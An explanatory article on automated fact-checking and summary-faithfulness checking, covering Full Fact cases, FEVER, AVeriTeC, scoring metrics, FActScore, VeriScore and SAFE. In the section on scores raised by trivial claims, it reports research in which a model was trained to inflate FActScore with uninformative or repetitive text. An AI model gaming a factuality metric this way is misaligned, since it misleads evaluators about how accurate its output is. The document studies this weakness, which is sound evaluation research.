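# Can language models verify factual claims and check summaries against sources without human judgement?

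## What checking a claim or a summary involves

Fact-checking means finding out whether a claim is true, where a claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. Newspapers and book publishers check their own copy before printing it. Over the last twenty years, specialist organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain have also come to check what politicians, newspapers and social media users say in public. A professional may need several hours or days to check a single claim, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). New claims appear much faster than that, which is the usual argument for automating the work.

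Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write many summaries, which has led to the related task of checking that a summary contains only what its source document supports. Software now often checks both claims and summaries. A checker is an automated system that gives a verdict on a claim or a summary, and a judge model is a general language model prompted to act as a checker.

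### One claim from start to finish

In August 2026 the political party Reform UK published a welfare plan stating that the share of Universal Credit (a British welfare benefit) paid to foreign nationals "rose to 15.5% in January 2026". Full Fact checked this statement in *Reform corrects claim that ‘rising’ share of Universal Credit went to foreign nationals* (2026).

Fact-checkers first decide whether a claim is worth checking. Full Fact explains in *How we fact check* that it prioritises claims with the most potential to harm people's lives, for instance because they have spread widely online or feature prominently in the press. It has its own AI tools to help find claims, which monitor broadcast transcripts and spot repeats of claims it has already checked, but it still describes finding the right claims as labour-intensive.

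The evidence came from the Department for Work and Pensions, which publishes monthly counts of people on the benefit by immigration status. In January 2026 about 1.3 million of roughly 8.4 million, or 15.5%, had neither British or Irish citizenship nor right of abode. The number was therefore real, but the claim described it wrongly. The share had been falling since June 2024, when it was 17.5%, and January 2026 was the lowest point in a series that began in April 2022. The figure also counted people, whereas Reform had written about spending. The department does not publish spending by nationality. The closest available figures came from an earlier Freedom of Information response on households with at least one foreign national, whose share of spending was 15.5% in 2022, 16.3% in 2023 and 16.5% in 2024. Those households include British spouses and children, so the two series are not comparable,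 but neither shows a rise to 15.5%.

Full Fact rated the claim "Incorrect" and explained what the figure does measure. Its researchers had also emailed Reform with questions, and the party then changed "rose to" to "was". A second researcher reviews every article before Full Fact publishes it.

A checker that only looked for the number would have found 15.5% in the official table and might have stopped there. Sometimes the evidence that would settle a claim does not exist, and the checker has to reason from what does. In *How many people in Britain don't speak English?* (2026), Full Fact checked a politician's claim that one million people in the country speak no English. The 2021 census had found 161,000 in England and Wales, but it was five years old. About 4.83 million people had moved to the UK since then, and Full Fact worked out that roughly a sixth of them would have to speak no English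 for the claim to be right. The share was one in forty among recent arrivals in the census whose main language was not English.

### The automated counterpart

Automated systems mostly copy this sequence. Guo and colleagues divide it into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production.

Claim detection picks out the sentences worth checking. One criterion is whether the public would want to know if a sentence is true. A less subjective one is whether evidence could be available, which rules out "I woke up at 7 am today" as well as opinions about art. A long text must also be split into atomic claims that each state one fact. Retrieval searches the web or a document collection and gives the results to the model. To weigh this evidence, many systems have used stance detection, which classifies each document by whether it supports or refutes the claim. Verdict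 prediction turns the evidence into a label, and justification production writes the explanation. A judge model can weigh the evidence, choose the label and explain it in a single answer, but these are still separate steps, even though they are harder to see.

Automated fact-checking differs in places from what professionals do. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents about how they work. The interviewees wanted primary sources such as court documents, official statements and raw data, and one avoided news reports because the media "will provide interpretation". Automated systems tend to rely on secondary material such as Wikipedia, news articles and existing fact-checks. The professionals also compared sources with one another, whereas stance detection assesses each document separately. When evidence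 was missing, they phoned or wrote to someone who knew, and in one newsroom the whole team had to agree before an article was published. Warren and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 31% of papers that set out to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence.

### Verdict labels

The simplest labels are true and false. Researchers usually prefer "supported" and "refuted" because, as Guo and colleagues explain, the system compares the claim with the evidence and often doesn't assess the evidence itself. A third label, "not enough evidence", covers claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

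How much evidence is enough is partly a convention. FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia, has guidance on the claim "Shakira is Canadian". If the evidence only calls her a Colombian singer, the answer should be "not enough info", because a person can hold two nationalities. An answer of "refuted" requires something more explicit, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. Journalists can be stricter with the person making the claim. Full Fact's *Figures don’t show 110,000 young Brits have left the UK since June* (2025) gave the verdict "False" to a Facebook post stating that 110,000 young Britons had left the country since June 2025, although the statistics for that period had not yet come out. The number probably came from an estimate for the year to March 2025. The claim would fit "not enough info" better under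 FEVER's convention. A checker that learned one convention will lose marks on a test that follows the other, even if it reads the claim and the evidence correctly.

Real claims can also be technically true but misleading. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a dataset of 4,568 claims that fact-checkers had investigated, and adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for such cases. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-step scale, the Truth-O-Meter, which Adair (2013) explains in *Principles of PolitiFact*. Full Fact writes its verdict in a sentence or two. These verdicts all differ from abstention, in which a checker gives no verdict because it is unsure.

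### True of the world, or true to the source

Checking a summary raises the question of faithfulness, which is easy to confuse with factuality. A statement is factual if it is true of the world, while a text is faithful if it contains only what its source document supports. A text can have either one without the other, and the Universal Credit case includes examples of both.

A checker that looks only at Reform's plan as first published should pass a summary stating that the foreign share of Universal Credit spending rose to 15.5%, because that summary is faithful to the plan, even though the claim is false. It should fail a summary stating that the foreign share of people on the benefit had been falling since 2024, which is true, because nothing in the plan supports it.

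*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, is the classic study of the distinction. Trained annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. One article, about the choice of Zac Goldsmith as a candidate for mayor of London, didn't give the year of the election, but a model's summary correctly put it in 2016, as did the journalist's own summary. The same model called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and assigned him to the wrong party. Maynez and colleagues called additions from outside the document extrinsic hallucinations, and distortions of what the document does contain intrinsic ones. More than 70% of the summaries written by the models of 2020 had at least one kind of hallucination, and over 90% of those models' extrinsic hallucinations were also factually wrong.

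A summary may add a correct detail, such as the year "2016", that is not in its source. Maynez and colleagues thought such additions acceptable if they were accurate and improved the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on whether to count them as errors. Allowing them may be reasonable for a news digest, but someone reading a summary of a contract or a patient's notes will normally want to know that everything in it came from the document. A summary can also be faithful in this sense, with everything in it supported by the source, and still omit an important caveat.

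A hallucination is content a language model produces that is false or that its source does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the word's shift in meaning from output not grounded in the input to output that is untrue. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides the subject into factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the checker was looking for.

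### From FEVER to judge models

FEVER was the first large test of claim verification. Annotators wrote single-fact claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then labelled each claim and marked the evidence. Thorne and colleagues' best system reached 50.91% accuracy on the label alone and 31.87% when it also had to find the right evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues later objected that such artificial claims are unlike those journalists check, and built AVeriTeC partly for that reason. Methods for checking summaries developed over the same period, as Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025) describe in *Trust but Verify*. FactCC (2020) was a small model trained on sentences from source documents that a program had altered, for instance by swapping names or adding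 a negation. QAGS (2020) generated questions from the summary and looked for the answers in the source. SummaC (2022) estimated the probability that the document's sentences entailed each summary sentence. Researchers then began prompting large models such as GPT-4 for a verdict. By 2026, Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues had surveyed language-model systems for verifying claims in *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models*. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that such models can verify many claims from memory, but that their performance depends on how the evidence is laid out in the prompt.

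### Three ways to do without human judgement

In FEVER and AVeriTeC, people gave verdicts, selected evidence, and provided the labels that machines were trained on and scored against. A claim that checking works "without human judgement" may refer to any of these three jobs.

It may mean that no person gives the verdict. This is the easiest condition to meet, since any judge model meets it by answering.

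"Without human judgement" may mean that no person has written or selected the evidence. Suppose a judge model with web search receives the Universal Credit claim today. It may well find Full Fact's article and repeat the verdict, in which case humans did all the checking. Published fact-checks are one form of curated evidence, which is evidence that people have selected or written for checking. People also produced the department's statistics, but not to test Reform's claim, so the statistics do not count as curated. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to exclude curated evidence by barring annotators from using the fact-checking article and restricting the search tool to pages older than the claim. Even so, they estimated that about 6% of answers in one part of the dataset came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the claim earlier. AVeriTeC's ready-made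 store of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim is an intermediate case. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares systems that use this store with systems that search the live web and systems that use no evidence. Whether a system can work without curated evidence matters most for new claims, which, as Warren and colleagues point out, have none yet.

Finally, it may mean that the checker was tuned or tested without human labels, which are verdicts given by people. Developers can tune a checker largely without them. A program generated the errors used to train FactCC, and in a later method, TrueTeacher, a large language model labels summaries to train a smaller model. Testing still relies on human labels, because researchers generally judge a new checker by how well it matches human verdicts. Lamsiyah and colleagues still call human evaluation the gold standard, even though annotators often disagree. A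 checker can therefore run without supervision while its reported accuracy still depends on a few hundred decisions by annotators.

### Scoring a checker

Suppose that people have labelled 200 summaries, 20 of them unfaithful, and that a checker has labelled the same ones. The counts are invented.

| | People: unfaithful | People: faithful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checker: unfaithful | 12 | 18 | 30 |
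| Checker: faithful | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match, here (12 + 162) / 200, or 87%. When few summaries contain errors, accuracy mostly reflects how few there are. A checker that passed all 200 summaries unread would score 90%, because it would get the 180 faithful ones right.

Precision and recall measure performance on one class at a time. For the unfaithful class, precision is the share of the summaries flagged by the checker that were unfaithful, 12 out of 30, or 0.40. Recall is the share of the unfaithful summaries that it flagged, 12 out of 20, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), here 0.48. For the faithful class, precision is 162/170, recall is 162/180 and F1 is 0.93. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.70, so the 20 unfaithful summaries count as much as the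 180 faithful ones. Some papers use the same name for a different formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Here that would give 0.71, but on skewed data the two formulas can give very different results, and *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) recommends the average of the class F1 scores.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75. Cohen's kappa treats the checker and the people as two raters and measures how far their agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The checker marks 15% of summaries unfaithful and the people mark 10%. If their labels were unrelated, they would agree on "unfaithful" 1.5% of the time and on "faithful" 76.5% of the time, 78% in all. Kappa is the observed agreement minus this chance agreement, divided by the largest value that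 difference could have: (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.41.

| | The checker | Passing everything | The checker, if half the summaries were unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Precision, unfaithful class | 0.40 | undefined | 0.86 |
| Recall, unfaithful class | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Macro F1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0 | 0.50 |

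The last column uses the same checker, which catches 60% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones, and changes only the proportion of summaries that are unfaithful. Most of its flags are now correct, whereas before most were wrong. Precision on a test set with many errors is therefore a poor guide to precision where errors are rare. Balanced accuracy is the only summary score that does not change, a property Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, where the score is called macro recall.

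Real test sets differ in how evenly their labels are distributed. FEVER's test set has equal numbers of each of its three labels, so a system that always gives the same answer gets a third of the labels right. In AVeriTeC's test set, 62% of the claims are refuted, because journalists tend to pick claims that look false. A system that always answered "refuted" would score 62% accuracy and 25% balanced accuracy.

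## Splitting a text into claims that can be checked

A chatbot's answer usually mixes right and wrong statements, so a single verdict on the whole text is not very informative. Even a sentence can be too large a unit. For *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues had people check biographies written by ChatGPT. The sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported ones. Annotators could label such sentences "partly supported", but they tend to disagree about what that means. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues for splitting because a checker that assesses the text as a whole may miss a lone error among correct statements. Many checkers of long texts therefore split them into atomic claims, look for evidence on each, and count the verdicts.

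### One sentence in three steps

Splitting a text into checkable claims involves extracting the atomic claims, rewriting each so that it stands alone, and dropping any that no evidence could settle. A language model can do all three from written instructions and a few examples.

Suppose an answer about France contains the sentence "It has a beautiful coastline and, as of 2026, a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The population figure is an example from *TriQua*, by Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), and the remark about the coastline is invented. Extraction gives two claims, one about the coastline and one about the population. Rewriting replaces "it" with "France", so the model needs to see the neighbouring sentences. The last step drops the coastline claim because beauty is a matter of opinion. This leaves one claim to check, "As of 2026, France has a population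 of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments."

The order of the steps can vary. Claimify, a method that Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) present in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, first drops the parts that can't be checked, then resolves ambiguities, then splits what remains into claims. It discards any sentence whose meaning readers would probably disagree on.

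The France claim still combines a number, a year and an exclusion. Splitting it further produces "France has a population of 64.5 million", which has lost its date and scope, so a search may turn up a different figure that contradicts it. If the claim stays whole, a wrong year makes all of it unsupported. Liu and colleagues keep the core statement and attach the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers, so a wrong year loses one point out of three. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, their scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, a small improvement on the 0.090 for a method that keeps such claims whole. Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that there is a right size, since a claim about California's plastic bag ban can be split until it yields "California exists". But claims can also be too large. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*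 (2026) reports in its error analysis that the checker accepted some compound claims on evidence for only part of them.

Splitting claims does not always improve accuracy. When Liu and colleagues tested short claims that came with their evidence, a model that judged each claim directly scored slightly higher than their own splitting method (F1 of 86.2 against 85.9), and clearly higher when they used a smaller model (87.6 against 83.5). If one piece is wrongly rejected, the whole claim is rejected too. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on a dataset where each piece had its own evidence, but lowered macro F1 by 0.07 on another where every piece got the same evidence.

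### What FActScore and VeriScore count

FActScore turned the verdicts on atomic claims into a single number:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

A biography with 30 claims, 18 of them supported by Wikipedia, scores 60%. A model's score is its average over the questions it answered. In 2023 ChatGPT scored 58% and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, 42%. Both models are long obsolete, but newer scores still build on the formula. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly fit these assumptions. They also warned that the score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by writing less.

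VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) counts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state together with the details needed to identify it. FActScore and SAFE, a successor that searches Google, split all of a text into claims, and SAFE's output included "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". Under FActScore, the statement that France has a beautiful coastline would count as a claim, and probably as an unsupported one. GPT-4's biographies contained about two verifiable claims per sentence and its short stories almost none.

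VeriScore also penalises short answers. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer, n the number of verifiable claims, and K the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to that kind of question. Then

precision = S / n, recall = min(S / K, 1)

and VeriScore, also written F1@K, is the F1 score of the two.

With K at 16, an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.80 but a recall of only 0.50, and scores 0.62. An answer with 14 out of 20 is less precise but scores 0.78. The weakness of this score is that K depends on which other models are in the test. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore to compare five ways of training models to be more factual. Raising K from 5 to 29 cut the untrained model's score on biographies from 0.44 to 0.33, although its answers were the same.

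Counting fewer claims can also leave errors out of the score. Metropolitansky and Larson asked people which sentences in Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a factual claim. VeriScore extracted claims from only 68% of those sentences. SAFE extracted claims from over 99% of them, but also from 93% of the sentences that people said had none. For Claimify, their own method, the figures were 94% and 12%.

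### How true claims can mislead

Some early failures were simple, such as unresolved pronouns. FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, but this claim cannot be checked without knowing who "his" refers to. Recent models do better. In a manual check of 410 extracted claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found 13 that made no sense alone and one that misstated the original.

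Missing context is harder to notice when a claim looks complete. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith argues for government regulation. If the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false. They therefore proposed checking each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all the context added, to see whether the verdict changes. With Google as the source of evidence, it changed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the extraction method.

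Rewriting a claim can also change its strength. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), FActScore turned a report that people "said they thought" something into a plain statement that they believed it. One remedy, used in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, is to copy claims word for word, so that the model cannot correct an error while extracting it. But copying leaves pronouns in place, so a method cannot fully preserve the original wording while also making each claim understandable on its own.

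A text can be false even when each claim in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang, 2024) found that models sometimes combine true facts about several people with the same name into one biography. FActScore counts each of these facts as correct. For four open models, a version of the score that keeps the namesakes apart was more than 10% lower.

Checking claims separately can also miss errors in the order of events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, split each into events, shuffled them, and had a model write a fluent story in the new order. In one summary, Mike was violent towards Amy, she left him, and she later went out with John. In the altered version, the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence. Zheng and colleagues then measured how often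 each checker scored the true version higher than the altered one. Guessing would give 50%. FActScore got 50.5%, and the best checker, GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, got 64%. Today's models would probably beat 64%, but a better model would not help FActScore much, because it checks each claim separately and every claim is true. Adding a separate check on the order of events did help.

### Scores raised by trivial claims

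If every claim counts equally, the easiest way to score highly is to state obvious truths. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained a small model to exploit this. Its ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54%, compared with 83% after training on uninformative text and 78% after training on repetitive text. The researchers then added a filter that keeps only claims that do not follow from one another and gives more weight to informative ones. With the filter, the uninformative biographies fell to 36% and the repetitive ones to 22%, while the ordinary ones lost only about four points.

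VeriScore's recall term does not solve this, since padding adds supported claims. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the biographies, even though the models had not been trained to pad. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one model answered that it did not know him, then added that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. VeriScore counted these statements as supported. It also counted bare song titles as claims and accepted "was a community leader" twice for the same person. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. Irrelevant claims probably inflate precision by less than this, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals.

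### An audit of 300 claims

The same study contains the most direct test of VeriScore's verdicts. Two of its authors independently labelled 300 claims, using the search results VeriScore had retrieved but without seeing its labels. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both rated for support (a kappa of 0.50), and both thought 24 of the 300 were not claims. On the 203 claims where they gave the same label, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

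VeriScore is therefore trustworthy when it accepts a claim but much less so when it rejects one. This makes its precision scores too low, especially for models that already score badly. The untrained model's biographies had a precision of 0.35. If the audit's rates held for all the model's claims, the true figure would be 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.57. A model with a score of 0.80 would rise only to 0.85, so the gap between the two would shrink from 45 points to 28. This correction is rough because it uses only claims on which the annotators agreed, and because the sample contained as many irrelevant claims as relevant ones, unlike real answers.

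These were errors in reading the evidence, since the annotators saw the same search results. True claims also count as unsupported when the search finds nothing about them, which lowers the score further, while padding raises it. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

### Which claims deserve a check

VeriScore's extraction step assumes that a model can identify which claims are verifiable. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) examined whether people can agree on a similar judgement. Two people with a degree in the relevant field decided whether each of 958 claims was scientifically worth checking. VeriScore's extraction model had drawn the claims from short scientific explanations by GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar.

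| Field | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical sciences and mathematics | 86% | 0.43 |
| Life sciences | 84% | 0.36 |
| Engineering | 69% | 0.31 |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 72% | 0.24 |
| Arts and humanities | 76% | 0.17 |
| All fields | 77% | 0.29 |

In arts and humanities, the two annotators gave the same answer 76% of the time, but one answer was so common that they would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance. Both thought "Deconstruction critiques logocentrism" was worth checking. They disagreed about whether to check the claim that Cynosarges, a gymnasium in ancient Athens, "contributed to the athletic landscape" of the city. One accepted it as a historical fact, and the other doubted that it was a scientific claim. Other disagreements came from vague wording. One engineering claim was that silver nanoparticles are "superior" for coating implants,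 with no mention of what they are superior to. Another claim was that migration can lead to "conflict", which one annotator thought could be checked and the other found too vague.

Better instructions might help. Agreement among the three annotators who marked the Copilot sentences for Metropolitansky and Larson, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), rose from 0.44 to 0.72 after two practice rounds in which they discussed their differences. But their task was easier, since they only had to decide whether a sentence contained a factual claim. A model that filters claims also has to follow a convention about which ones to keep, and people chose that convention when they wrote the prompt or the training examples.

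The multi-domain study also shows how much a score depends on the evidence source. Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored the models' explanations twice, using the same extraction model both times. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open version of FActScore, checked the claims against a survey article on the topic, and VeriScore checked them against web pages. The two scores barely correlated (r = 0.22). OpenScholar, a model tuned on scientific papers, scored lower than the general model it was built from against the survey article, but higher against web pages. Part of the difference may come from the formulas, since only VeriScore uses K. Amatya and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the claims and the checker fixed and replacing the web results with the person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty points, and the ranking of the training methods changed.

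## Finding evidence and judging claims about the world

Once a claim can be understood without its surrounding text, a checker needs something to compare it with. It can rely on what a model learned in training, but most systems that check claims about the world search for evidence first.

AVeriTeC, the dataset of claims that fact-checkers had investigated, is a common test for such systems. Its annotators did not always agree on the verdicts, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues report a kappa of 0.619.

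### From a claim to a verdict

In November 2020 the US congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that the country had reduced its greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this claim in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* to explain a competition they ran between automated fact-checkers.

Checking a claim starts with writing questions about it. For Griffith's claim, the annotators asked what total US emissions were in 2007, when they fell, and whether they rose again after 2017. Many of the best teams in the competition considered such questions essential and did not search only for the claim.

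The system then searches, either with a live search engine or in AVeriTeC's ready-made store of web pages, which averages nearly six million tokens (words or parts of words) per claim. Evidence was easier to find in the store than on the open web, because the store included the annotators' own sources and the organisers had built it partly from searches based on the annotators' questions and answers. But one team found that, for 297 of 500 claims, the software that extracted the text had failed on at least one of the annotators' sources.

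Six million tokens are too many to give a model, so the system has to select passages. Keyword methods such as BM25 rank passages by the words they share with the query. Embedding methods turn the query and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and pick the passages closest to the query. Several teams first narrowed the passages by keyword, then reordered them with embeddings. HerO, the system that came second, has a model write a hypothetical document about the claim to guide the search. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) later adapted this method as its baseline. Some systems search in several rounds and use what they have found to write the next question.

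Finally, a model reads the selected evidence and gives a verdict. US emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, a fall of 12%. A checker that saw only these figures would call Griffith's claim supported. But the answer to the third question included an estimate that emissions had risen by 3.4% in 2018, and the annotators chose "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The verdict therefore depended on asking about the years after 2017.

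*ClaimCheck* follows the same steps on the live web. For each question, its model reads up to five pages. It can use a page to answer the question, save the page as relevant without answering the question, or reject it. If it rejects all five, the system passes the question on as unanswered, which is useful information for the verdict. Another pass removes answers unrelated to the claim, because small models tend to summarise a page whether or not it is relevant.

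### When the evidence counts as good enough

A system could get many verdicts right by guessing, so AVeriTeC gives credit for a verdict only if the evidence is also adequate. In the 2024 competition, the organisers measured this by comparing the system's question-answer pairs with the annotators'. METEOR, a measure of how much two texts overlap in wording, gave each possible match a score between 0 and 1. A program then matched the pairs so that the total was as high as possible, using each pair at most once and counting only the system's first ten:

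evidence score = sum of the METEOR scores of the matched pairs / number of annotators' pairs

If the evidence score is below 0.25, the claim scores 0. Otherwise it scores 1 for the right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The AVeriTeC score is the average over all claims. Suppose the annotators wrote three pairs and a system found matches for two of them, with scores of 0.4 and 0.3. The evidence score is 0.7 / 3, or about 0.23, so the claim scores 0 even if the verdict is right.

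This scoring rule rewards similar wording more than good evidence. Members of 13 competing teams rated 278 samples of the systems' evidence. Their ratings of how much of the annotators' evidence these samples covered had almost no correlation with the automatic score (0.005). One system's evidence contradicted the annotators' figures but scored highly because it used similar words. Submitting each question three times raised the baseline's score by half a point.

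For the 2025 competition, Akhtar and colleagues therefore replaced METEOR with Ev2R, in which a language model splits the annotators' evidence into atomic facts and counts the share that the system's evidence supports. FActScore applies the same idea to biographies. Ev2R should be fairer to a checker that words its evidence differently or uses different measures from the annotators. For example, South Africa's alcohol consumption can be compared with that of other countries by its rank or by litres per person, and the two answers share few words. The method still depends on evidence that people collected. Some papers, including *From Verdict to Process* (2026), still use the old rule, so two results called "AVeriTeC score" may not be comparable.

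### Results on AVeriTeC since 2024

Twenty-one teams took part in 2024. The winner, which used GPT-4o, scored 63%, compared with 11% for the organisers' baseline. It scored 73% on refuted claims and 64% on supported ones, but only 19% on conflicting evidence and 12% on "not enough evidence". One team barred its model from giving the last two verdicts because the model chose them too often. After the event, the organisers found that the store for some claims contained the fact-checking articles about those claims. They removed the articles, but the published scores still reflect anything the systems copied from them.

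Systems also often answered "refuted" without enough evidence. When human raters judged a system's evidence insufficient for a verdict, the system had answered "refuted" 60% of the time and "not enough evidence" only 22% of the time. About two thirds of the claims in the test were false, so guessing "refuted" was usually correct.

In 2025 the winner scored only 33.17%, which reflects changes to the test rather than worse fact-checking. The evidence rule had changed, the claims were newer, and every system had to run on a single graphics processor, use models with freely available weights and take no more than a minute per claim. The organisers set these limits because they wanted systems that newsrooms could afford. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) points out that the top entries were the best under those limits, and that stronger systems exist without them. Systems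 remained weak on the two rare verdicts, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. No system scored above 0.1 on either, according to Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, but the test had only 17 claims of the first kind and 42 of the second.

Chen, He and Li (2026) report some of the most recent results in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*. They took an existing system, DEFAME, whose model plans its own searches, and gave it instructions that another model had distilled from the news agency AFP's published guidelines. The instructions cover matters such as how to check a quotation or judge whether two sources are independent. The new system, SkillCheck, searched AVeriTeC's store and scored as follows on the 500-claim development set, with a few duplicates removed. The first row is calculated from the share of refuted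 claims in that set.

| System | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answering "refuted" | 61% | 19% |
| DEFAME with GPT-4o | 70.8% | 43.9% |
| SkillCheck with GPT-4o | 74.8% | 50.2% |
| DEFAME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 46.2% |
| SkillCheck with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.9% | 47.7% |

The macro F1 scores show that even the best systems do poorly on at least some of the verdicts. *ClaimCheck* reports 62.6% accuracy on the same set, barely better than always answering "refuted".

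The instructions helped mostly by improving the searches. With GPT-4o, they raised accuracy by four points, three of which came from using them only while gathering evidence. Chen and colleagues cite earlier results in which systems scored 54% to 73% when they found their own evidence and about 82% or more when they were given the annotators' evidence. Better searching could therefore remove many errors, but some would remain even if the search were perfect.

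Pavlíček and colleagues studied those remaining errors by removing the search. They gave each model the annotators' evidence for a claim, mixed with passages about other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters gave the right verdict on 186 of 300 claims, while a model three times as large from the same family did so on only 156. The larger model declined to decide much more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. Both scores are below 82% partly because the researchers included extra claims with the two rare verdicts. When they left only the unrelated passages, the models and a more complex procedure built from them still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of those verdicts may have come from memory.

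Part of the difficulty is learning how annotators choose between verdicts. In *ClaimCheck*, a small Qwen model got 28% of verdicts right before training on AVeriTeC's human labels and 62.6% after. GPT-4o, without that training, got 39.6% with the evidence *ClaimCheck* had collected, but 53.2% from memory alone. The evidence probably led GPT-4o to choose "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" where the annotators chose "refuted", since reading it is unlikely to have made the model understand the claims less well.

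Two cases from Chen and colleagues show how hard it can be to decide whether there is enough evidence to judge a claim. One claim quoted Judge Amy Coney Barrett as saying at her Supreme Court hearing that she needed no notes because she had seven children and was used to stupid questions. SkillCheck confirmed that she had used no notes but found no source for the quotation. It answered "refuted", which matched the label. Another claim stated that 52% of Nigerians lived in urban areas. SkillCheck found an estimate of 53.5% for 2022 and a presidential speech that mentioned 52%, but no statistics for the right year. It answered "not enough evidence", but the label was "supported". Direct evidence was missing in both cases, so "not enough info" would have been a reasonable answer to either under FEVER's convention.

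### SAFE and the argument over "superhuman" checking

SAFE (Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) is the successor to FActScore and checks claims with Google. According to *EAVer* (2026), the model first makes a claim self-contained and confirms that it is relevant. If it is, the model writes and runs five search queries, one at a time, and then gives a verdict, which takes eight model calls and five searches in total. Later systems try to do this with fewer resources. EAVer is a small model trained to run the whole process, and it reached a macro F1 of about 73% and 74% on two sets of long answers.

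The SAFE team compared SAFE's verdicts on about 16,000 claims, from the biographies collected for FActScore, with existing labels from crowd annotators. SAFE and the annotators agreed on 72% of the claims. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76. If SAFE was correct whenever it agreed with the annotators, it would have been right about 93% of the time (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76). It also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators. The first version of the paper called this performance "superhuman".

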